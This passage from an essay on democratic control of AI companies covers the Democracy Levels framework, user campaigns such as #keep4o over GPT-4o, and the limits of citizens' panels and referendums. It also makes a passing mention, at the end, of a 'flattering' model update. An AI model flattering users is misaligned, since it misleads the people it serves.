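The Democracy Levels framework by Ovadya and colleagues is a scale for comparing such exercises by how much decision-making power an organisation has handed to a democratic process.

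| Level | What the organisation has given up |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it decides alone |
| 1 | Nothing formal, but it asks for advice when it chooses, on questions it chooses |
| 2 | The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | The decision is binding if it is feasible |
| 4 | Binding processes also start automatically when a stated condition is met |
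| 5 | The democratic system also decides when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at level 1 and say that Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached it too. OpenAI's survey also fits level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by setting rules beforehand for how it would edit the public's proposals and when it could reject them.

Facebook's votes are harder to classify. A petition of 7,000 comments automatically started a vote that could bind the company, which is formally close to level 4. But nobody could reach the threshold for a binding result, so in practice the votes were advisory, at level 1. Facebook also controlled the rules, so it could end the system even after 88% of voters had objected. The #keep4o campaign and Chatbot Arena gave the public no formal power, yet the campaign changed a product within days, which shows that formal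 power and actual influence can differ a great deal.

A higher level is not always better. For example, a binding vote among the ten busiest #keep4o accounts would have been worse than a well-run advisory survey. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews decisions about individual posts, operates at level 4 for those cases, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

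Ovadya and colleagues proposed the framework in a paper arguing for more democratic control of AI, but they accept that people should make most choices about their own use. They see a stronger case for collective decisions when a choice affects other people or when those affected cannot easily opt out. One of their examples is altering a model on which many people depend economically or emotionally, a description that closely fits GPT-4o. Representatives of all ChatGPT users, including people who had never cared about GPT-4o, could have considered how long to keep it and at what cost.

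### The case against panels

A panel of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate the opinion of a whole population but not of its smaller groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members on the panel, and estimates of their opinion would have a margin of error of up to about 22 percentage points. The panel might have included no one who depended on GPT-4o. Organisers can recruit extra members of affected groups, but they first have to decide which groups count as affected. People who accept an invitation to discuss AI may also differ from those who refuse.

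The organisers also set the agenda. They choose the question, the briefing material and the experts, and then interpret the answers. A company can ask how warm its chatbot should be without asking whether to release it or whether to train on people's conversations. At level 1 it can also decline to hold a panel on any subject where it expects an unwelcome answer. California's petitioners and Swiss initiative committees can force a question onto the ballot that the government would rather avoid, a power that no company panel has offered.

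Panels also have a weak mandate. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the public has no good reason to defer to a small group just because its members have thought about a question. After studying it, the members may no longer think like the people they are supposed to represent. Defenders reply that a panel is meant to show what people might conclude with time and information. That is a stronger reason to consider a panel's recommendations than to make them binding.

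Ireland has tried to solve this problem by following citizens' assemblies with referendums. An assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. In March 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care, which were also based on an assembly's recommendations but used wording the government had changed. The public had the final say both times, but the 2024 result doesn't show whether voters would have accepted the assembly's own version. A company could put a panel's proposal to its users in the same way, if it could persuade more than a tiny fraction of them to vote.

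### A permanent plebiscite or augmented deliberation

The political scientist David Altman, who is concerned with how AI could change referendums and initiatives, also wants to combine votes with deliberation. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that the work of launching an initiative has served as a filter. Campaigners have needed lawyers to draft a text, volunteers to collect signatures and money to persuade voters. AI reduces the work and money required, so there will be more initiatives, and fake supporters could make a small campaign look like a mass movement.

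Altman contrasts two possible results. In a "permanent plebiscite", leaders or campaigners constantly put decisions to the public for an immediate reaction, and few institutions can check the outcome. In "augmented deliberation", people use AI to understand proposals and test claims before they decide. Altman's proposals for achieving augmented deliberation include labels on AI-made political material, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, independent audits and publicly funded fact-checking tools.

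Another proposal is a compulsory cooling-off period, with structured public debate, between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote. Altman's examples of rushed votes, both held within weeks, are Qatar's constitutional referendum of November 2024 and a Hungarian government consultation in 2025 on Ukraine's accession to the European Union. However, rulers rather than citizens called these votes, so they show the danger of haste more clearly than the danger of initiatives that are easy to launch. The essay's main example of an AI-driven initiative is imaginary and set in 2029.

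The Swiss record is better evidence for the proposal because the long wait between qualifying and voting has left time for compromise. A cooling-off period works less well against a campaign with enough money to keep going. In California, months of argument over the billionaire tax also gave its opponents time to spend money.

Delay also favours whatever is already in place. If OpenAI had made the #keep4o campaigners wait six months for an answer, they would have spent those months without the model they wanted back. A waiting period before the removal would have let them keep using the model and given the company time to ask other users what they thought. The same waiting period before a popular but flattering update would have kept the older, less flattering model in place while testers looked for faults.
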